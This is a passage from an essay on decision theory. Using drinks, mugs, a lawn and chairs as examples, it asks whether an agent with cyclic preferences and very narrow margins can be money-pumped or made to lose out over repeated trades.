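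If free swaps are possible, trading around the cycle can still harm the agent. Suppose the items are drinks, and the agent can drink only after it stops trading. If it treats each offer as the last and the offers never end, it always has a reason to make one more swap, so it never drinks. Each swap is worth less than a cent to it, but it might have paid two dollars for a drink. An agent that is indifferent between the drinks has no reason to keep swapping and can stop with whichever one it is holding. A cyclic agent with foresight can see that accepting every offer means never drinking, but wherever it stops, it prefers the next drink.

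### Whether narrow margins add up

One might worry that a long cycle hides a large difference. Suppose an agent prefers each of 100 mugs to the next, and the last to the first, always by less than a cent. Could it swap its way from the first mug to one it likes $5 less?

The agent could have a $5 preference between two mugs that aren't neighbors in the cycle, but then it would no longer be safe from a money pump. Suppose it prefers mug 1 to mug 50 by $5. It also prefers mug 50 to mug 51, mug 51 to mug 52, and so on up to mug 100, which it prefers to mug 1. These preferences form a shorter cycle, and the exploiter can charge for the trade from mug 50 to mug 1. If the agent instead prefers mug 50 to mug 1 by $5, that preference forms a cycle with its preferences for mug 1 over mug 2, mug 2 over mug 3, and so on up to mug 50.

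This holds for any two items in a cycle of any length. If the agent would pay the smallest available amount to have one rather than the other, some cycle includes a trade that an exploiter can charge for. So if no exploiter can charge the agent, it never moves between two items that differ in value to it by more than the smallest payment. This supports the poster's rule, at least for a single copy of each item.

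By contrast, Rabinowicz's lawn-crossing cycle has many narrow margins and one wide one, so an exploiter can charge for restoring the lawn. Even without an exploiter, the people who cross it end up with a ruined lawn.

Losses from repeated choices can also add up. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 0.9 cents, and every morning someone uses the two free offers to make it give up A for B. If its margins add up, the loss after 30 years is worth about $99 to the agent, although nobody has charged it anything. It would then also be worth paying for a bundle of 30 years' drinks, so the agent is unpumpable only as long as it trades one drink at a time. With a margin of 10⁻⁷⁰ cents, the 30-year loss would be only about 10⁻⁶⁶ cents.

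The agent's loss also need not equal the exploiter's gain. Suppose A is worth $5 more than B to the exploiter, but the agent cannot sell either. By making the two free offers, the exploiter gains $5 while the agent loses less than a cent. But the exploiter could also have got A by offering an indifferent agent B and a cent for it, so the cycle saved the exploiter one cent.

But an agent's margins in money may be narrow because money is very important to it, even if the items matter to it too. Someone who needs every cent for medicine might refuse to pay one for a much more comfortable chair. If their preferences among three chairs were cyclic, an exploiter might collect no money from them but could get them to stand for a few minutes before each trade. The poster's rule is safe only if the agent's margins are narrow in everything it cares about.
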